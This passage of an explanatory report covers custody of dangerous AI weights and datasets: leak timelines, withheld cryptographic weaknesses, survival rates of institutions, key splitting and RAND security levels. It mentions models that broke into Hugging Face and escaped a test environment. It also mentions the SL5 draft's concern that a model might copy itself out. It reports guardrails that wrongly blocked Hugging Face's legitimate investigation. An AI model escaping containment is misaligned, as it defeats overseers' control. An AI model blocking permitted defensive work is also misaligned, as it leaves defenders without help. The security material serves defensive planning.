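Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an attacker could obtain such knowledge. The twenty participating experts rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. These ratings are expert judgements and do not measure how often such leaks happen, but they suggest that a developer could protect its weights very well and still lose much of its lead.

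Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, whereas applying a stolen technique takes chips, data and skilled engineers. But the thief can use the technique in every later model. RAND gives the example of training language models on human ratings of their answers. Someone who had obtained this method before publication could have made every model they trained afterwards much more useful. A single leak of this kind can therefore shorten the custody period of models the developer has not yet built.

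The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. Under the highest security level RAND describes, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff might face travel restrictions and have to live on site. The experts largely agreed that strong protection would require severe measures, but they disagreed about whether it justified the harm to research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. A company that accepted these restrictions might keep its secrets longer but make fewer valuable discoveries. It also could not stop others from finding the same technique independently, which RAND says can take anything from weeks to years.

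### The withheld cryptographic findings

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December 2026 are a test of how long a discovery can stay secret. In a joint statement on OpenAI's website, the companies said that researchers at each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and they have always existed. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not disclose the algorithms affected, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the matter from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat,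 separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

Separate discovery makes secrecy harder to maintain. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, but two teams made discoveries of the same kind within "recent months", and a third could follow. Suppose that five other groups can search for a particular flaw and that each has a 5 per cent chance per month of finding it. The chance that none of them has found it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent, after six months and about 5 per cent after a year. Real discoveries would probably cluster, because groups with similar models become able to find the same flaw at about the same time. The flaw might then stay secret until other models reach the necessary level and become known soon afterwards. The companies noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

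News that a flaw exists makes it easier to find, because others learn that a search is worthwhile. Hints about where to look help further. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and said AI companies had briefed him, was asked in public what was affected. According to Gongora, in *Digital security*, he replied that people should assume "anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography", two widely used systems. He may only have meant to encourage caution, since quantum computers would threaten both anyway. Replacing a system across the internet also inevitably shows everyone which system is being replaced. The day after Prince's reply, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

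Anthropic had already lost control of a less sensitive secret. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that in November the company privately shared findings on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the newer encryption standards, with several cryptographers. Rumours of a devastating breakthrough spread before the company published. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title, a string computed from the text that would let him prove later that he had known it. By the next morning someone had recovered the title from the hash, and Anthropic released the papers that evening. The findings posed no practical threat to current systems, and one critic, Elliot Glazer, said the weeks of secrecy had caused unnecessary panic.

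The case for withholding the more serious findings is that defenders need time to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rest on different mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic say the weaknesses do not affect the standards the US government has adopted. Both companies plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Ordinary users who install updates will get much of the protection automatically, and Martin reports that post-quantum encryption already covers about 70 per cent of British internet traffic.

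Governments have allowed much more time. The NCSC wants the highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate* gives 2035 as the date for completing the work. An order this year moved the American federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. If the secret lasts a year, that will be long enough for the companies' own switch but years short of these deadlines. Whitehouse said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. If he is right, a third team could find the flaw without putting the public in immediate danger, though a hostile state might still use it.

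Withholding gives less protection to messages already intercepted. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to read once they can. New encryption cannot protect those copies, nor can it protect encrypted model weights already stolen.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography is strong because people have spent decades openly trying to break it. She doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few AI laboratories, so a pause would not stop an adversary from finding the same weaknesses. She has a commercial interest in continued investment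 because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest. Her position is consistent with what the two companies did, and they cite her in their statement.

Her argument also implies that the secrecy should end. While the findings stay secret, independent cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are or look for related ones. Anthropic published a finding of this kind in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that was still a candidate for standardisation. No production system was at risk. HAWK's developers withdrew it the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. For systems already in use, a sensible compromise would be to withhold the method until the most important users have switched, and to publish earlier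 if someone else finds it.

### Whether a few months are worth having

If outsiders will catch up in half a year, whether vaults, guards and inspectors are worth paying for depends mostly on what people do with the delay. The delay doesn't protect hospitals, for example, if they are still running the same vulnerable software when it ends.

Defenders have shown that they can use a short head start. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in their own systems. ITWeb reports that the project uncovered more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities within weeks. That is a large gain from a short delay, but the flaws must be repaired before anyone is protected. In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled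 attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In their letter, the companies called this period "the defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Several signatories sell AI models or security services, but the number of flaws found through Glasswing supports their claim that much needs repair.

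Restricting a model can also leave defenders without it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the guardrails on advanced closed models blocked some of Hugging Face's efforts to investigate because the models misclassified the work as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies argued that month that defenders need models comparable to those their attackers use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed with the related claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. The Hugging Face case shows that the delay helps defenders only if the custodian arranges their access in advance. But each new user is another way the model could escape, so the custodian has to weigh faster repairs against a greater chance of losing control of the model early.

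A developer can also repeat the delay with each new model. If it withholds each one for six months and outsiders stay six months behind, defenders always have about six months to prepare for the next set of abilities. Defenders still have to keep up, and a leaked technique could shorten the delay for several models at once.

The time needed to re-create a dataset varies widely, so some can justify much longer custody. Anyone can quickly rebuild a collection of public virus sequences, as the researchers who retrained Evo 2 in effect did. To repeat new measurements of how changes to a dangerous virus affect its behaviour, another group would need a suitable laboratory, trained staff and permission. More computing power does not by itself supply those things, which is a good reason for the proposed pathogen data tiers to concentrate on new data. The advantage may not last, because better models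 could predict some of the results and automated laboratories could make the rest cheaper to obtain. A custodian of such data should estimate what it would cost a competent outsider to repeat the work, and revise the custody period when that cost falls.

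## How long custodians survive

A dataset that outsiders could not reproduce for thirty years needs a custodian that will last that long, so anyone planning to hold an artefact for decades needs some idea of how often institutions cease to exist. The custodian's survival hardly matters for a withheld model with a six-month lead, because even an average company has about a 97 per cent chance of lasting another six months.

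The usual measure is the hazard rate, the chance per year that something fails, given that it has not failed yet. If the hazard rate λ is constant, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), and half of any group will have failed after ln 2 ÷ λ years, its half-life. A fifty-year-old institution is then as likely to last another year as a five-year-old one.

### Companies and laboratories

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) traced about 26,500 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped reporting them. A company's risk of dying was roughly the same at any age, and the half-life was about ten years in every sector.

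The estimated half-life depends on how the analysis treats companies that were still alive when the data ended. Excluding them gives seven years, which is too short because it discards the longest-lived companies. Methods that include them give 10.5 to 12 years. The early records are also incomplete and show almost no deaths in the first twenty years, but starting the analysis in 1975 changes the half-life by less than two years. A half-life of 10.5 years corresponds to a hazard of 6.6 per cent a year.

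Anthropic has promised to keep model weights for at least as long as the company exists. If it were an average listed company, that promise would have an even chance of lapsing within about ten years. The comparison is rough, because companies that started larger lived longer, which favours the big AI developers, and because the data end before the AI industry took its present form.

Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 per cent of these corporate deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8 per cent. Another 15 per cent of the companies simply left the stock market. After a merger, the servers and most of the staff usually still exist, but the new owner may not know what it has bought or may not want to pay to guard it.

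Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens are a closer match for custodians of AI models. In the United States they must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work on agents such as anthrax and Ebola virus. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions gave up their registration, while the number registered fell from 291 to 230. About 4 per cent left each year, which implies a half-life of about 17 years, so these custodians come and go almost as often as companies do. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the material. Before an institution can leave, the law requires it to document that it has destroyed all its regulated material or transferred it to another registered holder.

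### Constitutions and states

Governments hold the most dangerous materials partly because people expect governments to last, but their constitutions often do not. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions* reports that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years. An earlier count of some 760 constitutions, reported by the University of Illinois, put the average age at 16 years, and Ginsburg said that many failed very early. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that just 14 of about 900 constitutions had lasted 100 years. If constitutions failed at a constant rate with a half-life of 19 years, about 23 of the 900 would last that long. Many of the 900 are too recent to have done so, so the figures are reasonably consistent.

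State laboratories usually stay open when a country adopts a new constitution. France adopted one in 1958 and kept its ministries, army and nuclear programme. Data on how long constitutions last are therefore a poor guide to whether a storage facility will keep running, but a better guide to how long a legal commitment about its contents will hold.

Norway's constitution dates from 1814, and Ginsburg and Melton attribute its long life mainly to how easily Norwegians can amend it. By the same reasoning, a custody charter that nobody can amend may fail the first time circumstances change. But as the smallpox extensions showed, a flexible arrangement can last a long time by becoming something its founders did not agree to.

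States last longer than constitutions. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) analyses states with methods used to study the risk of death in ageing people. The data cover 324 pre-modern states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The risk that a state would end rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, and some states lasted for millennia. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study, thinks that droughts and other catastrophes were often only triggers, and that their effect depended on what was already happening inside the society.

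It is uncertain how much of this applies to modern states. The University of Exeter notes that they differ from pre-modern ones in many ways, although Scheffer expects some of the same mechanisms to operate, such as anger over unfairness and scarcity. If he is right, a custodian should not take a century of stability as proof that the next century will be safer. Custody can also outlast the state. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, its smallpox collection passed to Russia.

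### The long-lived exceptions

The oldest surviving universities are a poor guide to how long universities last, because a list of them leaves out every university that closed. Bologna and Oxford have been teaching for more than 800 years, which makes a half-life of ten or twenty years look far too pessimistic. But the University of Paris was about as old as Oxford when the French revolutionary government abolished it in 1793.

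Selection does not explain everything, because some organisations must have a much lower hazard than the average. Daepp and colleagues calculated that if 100 million companies faced a constant hazard of 10 per cent a year, about 4,500 would survive for 100 years and none for 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe are centuries old. The builder Kongo Gumi, reputedly founded in 578, did not go into liquidation until 2006.

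A mixture of strong and weak institutions produces this pattern. Suppose that half of all custodians have a hazard of 2 per cent a year and the other half 11.2 per cent, an average of 6.6 per cent. After sixty years, 15 per cent would still exist, compared with 2 per cent if every custodian had the average hazard. Nearly all of the survivors would be from the stronger half. Old age is therefore some evidence of strength, and a reason to prefer an old national laboratory or university to a five-year-old company as a long-term custodian, if the older institution can also provide the security.

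An institution can survive and still lose track of what it holds. In 2014, staff moving laboratories on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox. The NIH had never closed, so a survival curve for institutions would not have counted this as a failure.

### What nuclear regulators assume

Radioactive waste outlasts most institutions, so regulators have had to decide how long they can count on anyone to look after it. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules for low-level waste require the landowner or a custodial agency to control access to a closed disposal site, monitor it and manage the money for its care. Planners may not rely on these controls for more than 100 years after the operator hands over the site.

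The same limit applies to spent fuel and to high-level and transuranic waste under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Assurance requirements*. Agencies should keep active control of a site for as long as is practicable, but when they calculate whether the waste will stay isolated, they must assume that those controls contribute nothing after 100 years. The federal government is nevertheless committed to keeping ownership of the sites, according to guidance in the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations.

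Allowing for a century of control is generous given the survival data, although it looks cautious beside the thousands of years for which some waste stays dangerous. At the average listed company's yearly hazard, about one custodian in 700 would last a century, and at the rate for constitutions, about one in 40. For a century of control to be 95 per cent likely, the yearly hazard would have to be about 0.05 per cent, less than a hundredth of the figure for listed companies. The rule is easier to defend because it does not depend on companies, since operators may bury other people's low-level waste only on land that the federal government or a state owns.

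Other countries allow longer. France plans for 300 years of surveillance at its surface disposal sites for short-lived waste. That is about ten half-lives of caesium-137, an important hazard in such waste, so roughly a thousandth of the original amount would remain. The period is based on how quickly the waste decays, and the institution is expected to last that long.

The American limit may also change. The NRC (2026) proposed a major update to its low-level waste rules on 25 June and plans to issue the final version on 15 December, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

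In 2000, the US National Research Council advised the Department of Energy on the contaminated sites left by nuclear weapons production. It told planners to assume that many of the sites' physical barriers and institutional controls would eventually fail, and to design for that. On this view, fences and deed restrictions offer little protection unless someone has also worked out what happens after people forget them.

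Custodians of AI models could use the same method without adopting the same time limit. They would set a date after which they no longer rely on their own institution, and identify what would protect the public from then on. Depth, rock and radioactive decay provide that protection for buried waste. For stored weights, the nearest equivalent is deletion that happens by the cut-off date even if nobody is left to order it.

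### How often laboratories let pathogens out

Custody can also fail while the custodian is functioning well. In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched journals, databases and media reports for accidents. They found 309 infections among people who worked or studied in laboratories, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes. In 12 of the 16, the pathogen got past the laboratory's outer barrier.

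The consequences varied widely. A vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant in 2019, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that usually comes from livestock. Foot-and-mouth virus leaked through damaged drains at Pirbright in 2007 and contaminated nearby farms. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing within nine months in 2003 and 2004. The Singapore and Taiwan escapes each caused one case, and the Beijing escape caused 11. Most of the other escapes infected nobody.

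These counts do not give a hazard rate, because nobody knows how many laboratories they cover. Twelve external escapes in almost 22 years is about 0.55 a year. That would be a yearly chance of 0.55 per cent per laboratory if there were 100 laboratories, or 0.055 per cent if there were 1,000. The count is also too low, by an unknown amount. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), a later review, found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. Three more years are unlikely to account for more than twice as many infections, so much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers searched and what they included.

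The Federal Select Agent Program has better figures, because the number of institutions it regulates is known and the law requires them to report. In 2024 it received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of theft. "Release" is defined broadly and includes a needlestick injury or a spill outside a safety cabinet. Unregistered laboratories, such as those that test patients' samples, sent 190 of the release reports. The other 83 came from the 230 registered institutions, or about one report for every three institutions. According to the program, no release made anyone ill in 2024, while one worker fell ill in 2023, when there were 215 reports.

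Eight of the nine losses in 2024 were record-keeping errors, for example because someone had used up or destroyed a sample without updating the inventory. In the remaining case, the institution found the material. This is reassuring about theft, but routine errors in an inventory would make a real theft harder to notice.

The programme has no report of illness among the general public from work in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003. The last ten of those years amount to roughly 2,600 laboratory-years. If the yearly chance of such an illness had been above about 0.12 per cent per laboratory, the chance of having none over those ten years would have been less than 5 per cent. This estimate does not cover harmless escapes. In 2015, the US military's Dugway Proving Ground was found to have shipped live anthrax that its staff believed they had killed, which Blacksell and colleagues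 count as an external escape with no infections.

A well-run laboratory can therefore keep the chance of a harmful escape well below 1 per cent a year. The risk may be higher for model weights, because stealing a sample from a freezer requires someone to be there, whereas an attacker can try to copy weights every day from anywhere with a network connection.

### The chance of lasting thirty or sixty years

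The closure rate and the escape rate can go into a single calculation. At 6.6 per cent a year, a custodian has a 14 per cent chance of lasting 30 years and a 2 per cent chance of lasting 60. Custody can continue after a closure, however, if a successor takes over the artefact properly. Let *q* be the share of closures that end in a sound handover and *x* the yearly hazard of escape. The chance that the artefact is still in custody after *t* years, and has never escaped, is

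e^(−[0.066 × (1 − *q*) + *x*] × *t*)

The table gives results for several values of *q*, first with no risk of escape and then with a risk of 1 per cent a year. The 1 per cent is a planning figure, set higher than the laboratory record because weights are easier to attack.

| Closures that end in a sound handover | 30 years, no escapes | 60 years, no escapes | 30 years, 1% escape risk | 60 years, 1% escape risk |
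|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 37% | 14% | 28% | 8% |
| 90% | 82% | 67% | 61% | 37% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 73% | 53% |

Improving handover makes by far the largest difference at first. Raising *q* from zero to 90 per cent lifts the 30-year figure from 14 to 82 per cent. No plausible improvement in the custodian's own lifespan would do as much, since doubling the half-life to 21 years would raise the figure only to 37 per cent. Once about 85 per cent of closures end in a successful handover, failed handovers add 1 per cent a year to the hazard, the same as escapes. Beyond that point, halving the risk of escape helps more than halving the share of handovers that fail.

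The formula also gives the highest hazard compatible with a chosen level of confidence. For a 90 per cent chance of unbroken custody over 30 years, the total hazard must stay below 0.35 per cent a year. If nine in ten handovers go well and the risk of escape is 1 per cent a year, the total hazard is 1.66 per cent a year, and the chance of unbroken custody falls below 90 per cent after little more than six years. A custodian that cannot improve on those figures should be wary of promising 30 years of unbroken custody.

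### Where real cases depart from the calculation

The assumption that nine in ten handovers are sound is a guess, but data on company deaths give a rough range. If only bankruptcies and liquidations end badly, 92 per cent of handovers are sound, and custody has an 85 per cent chance of lasting 30 years, before allowing for escapes. Daepp and colleagues could not assign a specific cause to 28 per cent of the deaths, and if all of those end badly too, the chance of lasting 30 years falls to 49 per cent. The outcome depends on what a custodian arranges while it is still solvent and on whether its successor can do the work.

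The calculation also assumes that closure and escape are independent, and they probably are not. A company running out of money lays off guards and security engineers, sells equipment and loses staff who know where the copies are. At this hazard, an average of two custodians would close in 30 years, each after such a period. If one in twenty of the apparently sound handovers leaves behind a copy that later escapes, the 30-year figure in the table falls from 61 to 56 per cent.

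The risk of failure also changes over time. A constant rate fits neither constitutions, which tend to fail early, nor states, which become more fragile as they age. A model's risk of escape is probably highest in its first months. The formula also gives an escape in year 25 the same weight as one in year one, so the 39 per cent chance of failure overstates the danger to the public from a model that others have long since matched. For a dataset that nobody has re-created, a late escape could do as much harm as an early one.

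The hardest assumption to fix is that a successor's problems are unrelated to the custodian's. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, find that wars and other crises destabilise constitutional orders, and shocks that large rarely affect only one institution. A company, the national laboratory that agreed to take over its models and the court that would enforce the agreement may all depend on the same government. Even if nine in ten closures end well in ordinary years, almost none might in the year that government falls.

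## Storing weights and datasets securely

A custodian has to keep other people away from the artefact for thirty years and still be able to open it at the end. These aims often conflict, because extra copies and spare keys protect against loss but give a thief more targets.

### Copies and where to keep them

A developer that hands out copies of a model's weights relies on the recipients not to leak them, as Meta did with its language model LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and Meta could not recall the files. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect model weights, reported at least one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The other was a model from the French company Mistral,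 which an employee of an early customer put online in January 2024. Neither leak did much harm, and Meta released LLaMA's successor openly in July 2023, but a more dangerous model would have spread just as easily.

RAND (2024) listed priorities for developers, starting with moving all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems and then reducing the number of people with access. It said that developers had not widely adopted any of the listed measures, although all were feasible within a year. One forgotten copy on a less secure server can make the protection of the others useless, so a custodian also has to stop staff from making copies it doesn't know about.

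An artefact kept in one place could be lost to a single fire or bankruptcy, but each extra copy gives thieves another target. Encryption at rest, which means scrambling a file while it is in storage, reduces this conflict. A program combines the file with a key, usually a random string of 256 binary digits, and the result looks like noise to anyone without the key. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, far too many to try. A custodian can therefore keep three or four encrypted copies in different cities, as long as the keys are stored elsewhere. A thief who takes one of these copies cannot use it without the key, at least while the encryption method remains sound.

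The custodian must also decide whether to connect the store to a network. Nobody can remotely copy an encrypted disk that is kept offline in a vault. But a model in daily use has to be on machines that staff or customers can reach, and its weights must be decrypted to run, so encryption at rest doesn't protect them while the model is running. The safest plan is to move a model offline as soon as regular use ends, but a developer that still offers the model to users, as Anthropic does with Claude Opus 3, can't take its only working copy offline.

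### Splitting the key

Encryption lets the custodian guard a short key instead of a huge file. A single keyholder can sell the key, lose it or die, but if five people each have a copy, any one of them can open the file alone. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids both problems. It can divide a key among five people so that any three can rebuild it, while any two together learn nothing about it.

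The method uses a property of parabolas: three points fix the curve, but two do not. Suppose the key is the number 42. The custodian picks two more numbers at random, say 5 and 3, and forms the curve

*f*(*x*) = 42 + 5*x* + 3*x*²

The five holders receive the curve's heights at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 50, 64, 84, 110 and 142. The custodian then erases the key and the two random numbers. The key is the height at *x* = 0, and the first three holders can recover it by calculating 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Two holders cannot recover the key, because a parabola through their two points could have any height at *x* = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainders after division by a large prime, because the size of ordinary whole numbers would reveal information about the key.

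This arrangement fails if too few holders remain to open the file, if enough holders collude, or if a thief obtains enough shares. The table uses invented probabilities. Each of five holders has a 10 per cent chance per year of becoming unavailable and a 2 per cent chance of turning dishonest or losing the share to a thief, with these events treated as independent.

| Holders needed to rebuild the key | Yearly chance that too few remain | Yearly chance that enough collude |
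|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 9.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.008% |
| 4 of 5 | 8% | Below 0.0001% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | Below 0.0001% |

Over thirty years, requiring any three of seven holders works better than requiring three of five, which looks like a good compromise for one year. Even if the custodian replaces missing holders annually, the chance of losing the key over thirty years is 23 per cent with three of five, compared with about 0.5 per cent with three of seven. The chance of successful collusion with three of seven is about 0.8 per cent over the same period.

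These figures are for a custodian that issues new shares every year. Shares from different years cannot be combined, so a thief has to collect three from the same year. Holders must also destroy their old shares, because three from any one past year would still reveal the key.

Making the key holders independent of one another is harder. If all seven work for one company, its chief executive can order three of them to open the file, and all seven can lose their jobs in a day if the company goes bankrupt. A custodian should therefore give some shares of the key to people at other institutions and make sure that no single employer controls three. The key is also vulnerable when it is used, because it then exists in full on one machine, and whoever controls that machine could copy it. A tamper-resistant device that combines the shares and never releases the key reduces that risk.

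### RAND's five security levels

Custodians can use RAND's study to match such precautions to the attackers they expect. RAND identified 38 ways of stealing weights, estimated which attackers could use each one, and defined five security levels. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of storage rules |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Weights stay inside the organisation; staff need permission for access; the system logs it |
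| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never laptops; 256-bit encryption with managed keys; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | A few central locations; no direct reading of weights; at most 20 people able to copy them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; limits on outgoing data built into hardware; weights encrypted even during use |
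| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network; constant supervision; no back-up route for recovering keys |

The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

SL3 changes researchers' work the most, because even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly. They can send inputs through an approved program and receive the model's outputs, or run their own code on a system that restricts how much data leaves it. RAND suggests an allowance of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. A frontier model can fill a terabyte or more, but a thief may be able to take a smaller copy, because a model still works fairly well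 when each weight is rounded to four binary digits. RAND therefore advises custodians to assume that a model can be compressed at least tenfold, which would reduce a one-terabyte model to about 100 gigabytes. One researcher would need more than eight years to take that much within the allowance, by which time outsiders would long since have built an equivalent, but fifty researchers acting together would need two months.

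Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered these limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Some also insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Most agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but opinions about the top two levels ranged from believing that SL3 measures would already stop every attacker to believing that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

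RAND's levels also measure only protection against theft. The study did not cover the model's availability, so a custodian could follow every rule in the table and still lose its last readable copy. The SL5 rule against back-up routes to the keys increases that risk, because nobody could recover the model if too many key holders disappeared.

### From levels to working plans

RAND presented its security levels in 2024 as guidance rather than as a checklist for engineers. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, provides a checklist for the middle level. It lists 262 controls, adapted from a catalogue that US government agencies already use, to counter 31 of the more feasible ways of stealing weights. RAND designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them gradually over six to twelve months.

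That is quick for a security programme but slow compared with how long a model's weights are worth keeping secret. If outsiders need four to ten months to match a new model, a developer that begins this work when training ends may not reach SL3 until secrecy has lost most of its value. The controls therefore have to be in place before training starts.

Security Level 5 (SL5) takes years of preparation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the parts that a company cannot add at short notice. The preliminary draft, dated March and posted in May, comes from the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025. The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It plans for an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

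The draft puts all development and internal use of the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building and running only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow a theft even if every other defence failed. Staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted disks. The limit could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites would need to exchange large amounts of data continually. The task force lists this problem as unsolved.

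The buildings would follow US rules for rooms that hold intelligence material. These rules require continuous walls, floors and ceilings, as well as shielding against stray radio signals. They ban wireless devices and allow windows only where safety codes demand them. People enter through paired doors that admit them one at a time, and two people with the highest internal clearance must be present whenever anyone is inside. Converting an ordinary data centre to this standard would be very expensive for a company.

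Secure chips take just as long to develop, because customers have to ask for better features while a chip is still being designed. The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for part of that protection, and chip makers generally do not promise that their products will withstand physical attack.

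Staff would fall into five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Any operation on the most sensitive weights would need two people, at least one of them from the top level. A developer could enforce this by splitting a key between them. The task force doubts that private background checks are good enough against foreign intelligence services, because companies lack governments' information and legal powers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme that would work on hardware, software, staff and facilities together.

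The draft notes that a model might try to copy itself out, and many of its defences against spies would also hinder a model. But it leaves measures designed specifically for misbehaving models to a later version, which is an important gap. After OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July, those measures look as urgent as secure buildings.

### How the leading companies compare

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of RAND's five levels. Protothema's summary attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. A company at that level should withstand ordinary criminals but not a determined state. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says Reuters could not independently verify the report. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, the report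 gives no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that they could do much more and that the government should require it.

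Anthropic replied that defending the most powerful models against states needed more investment and was a national security problem for government and industry to solve together. OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies Protothema reported. Anthropic had already conceded in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state-backed hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. The anonymous rating is therefore believable, at least for Anthropic, though a single number doesn't show which of the many SL3 measures are missing.

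Better security takes time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), an essay Anthropic's chief executive published in November, described what the company was doing. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number shows that the search was worthwhile, but also how many weaknesses those systems had. Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own, which removes some suppliers that an attacker could exploit. Claude helps write the replacements, which will be part of the system that stores its successors, so people need to check that code with particular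 care.

The data-labelling contractors who used Mythos Preview without authorisation in April 2026 went through Anthropic's own service and never touched the weights, so a good rating for weight storage would not have prevented the misuse. RAND's study does not cover misuse of such services. Anthropic could cut off the contractors' access, whereas Meta could do nothing about LLaMA once the files were public. That is a strong reason to let outside partners use a model remotely instead of sending them a copy. The partners' credentials then need the same care as the custodian's own, and they should expire quickly and give access only to the models the work requires.

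### Releasing keys only to approved hardware

Some customers insist on running a model on their own machines, often because a government wants its data to stay inside the country. The developer then has to send them the weights and has no technical means of enforcing its contract with them. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells secure computing services, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this situation. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how it works.

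The developer sends the customer encrypted weights and controls the key through a program called a key broker. To run the model, the customer's machine requests a single-use random challenge from the broker. The processor, and the AI chip if the developer requires it, then sign a statement that includes the challenge and a measurement of the software they are running. The broker checks that the signatures are genuine, recent and not revoked, and that the software meets the developer's conditions. If these checks pass, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only that workload can open. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

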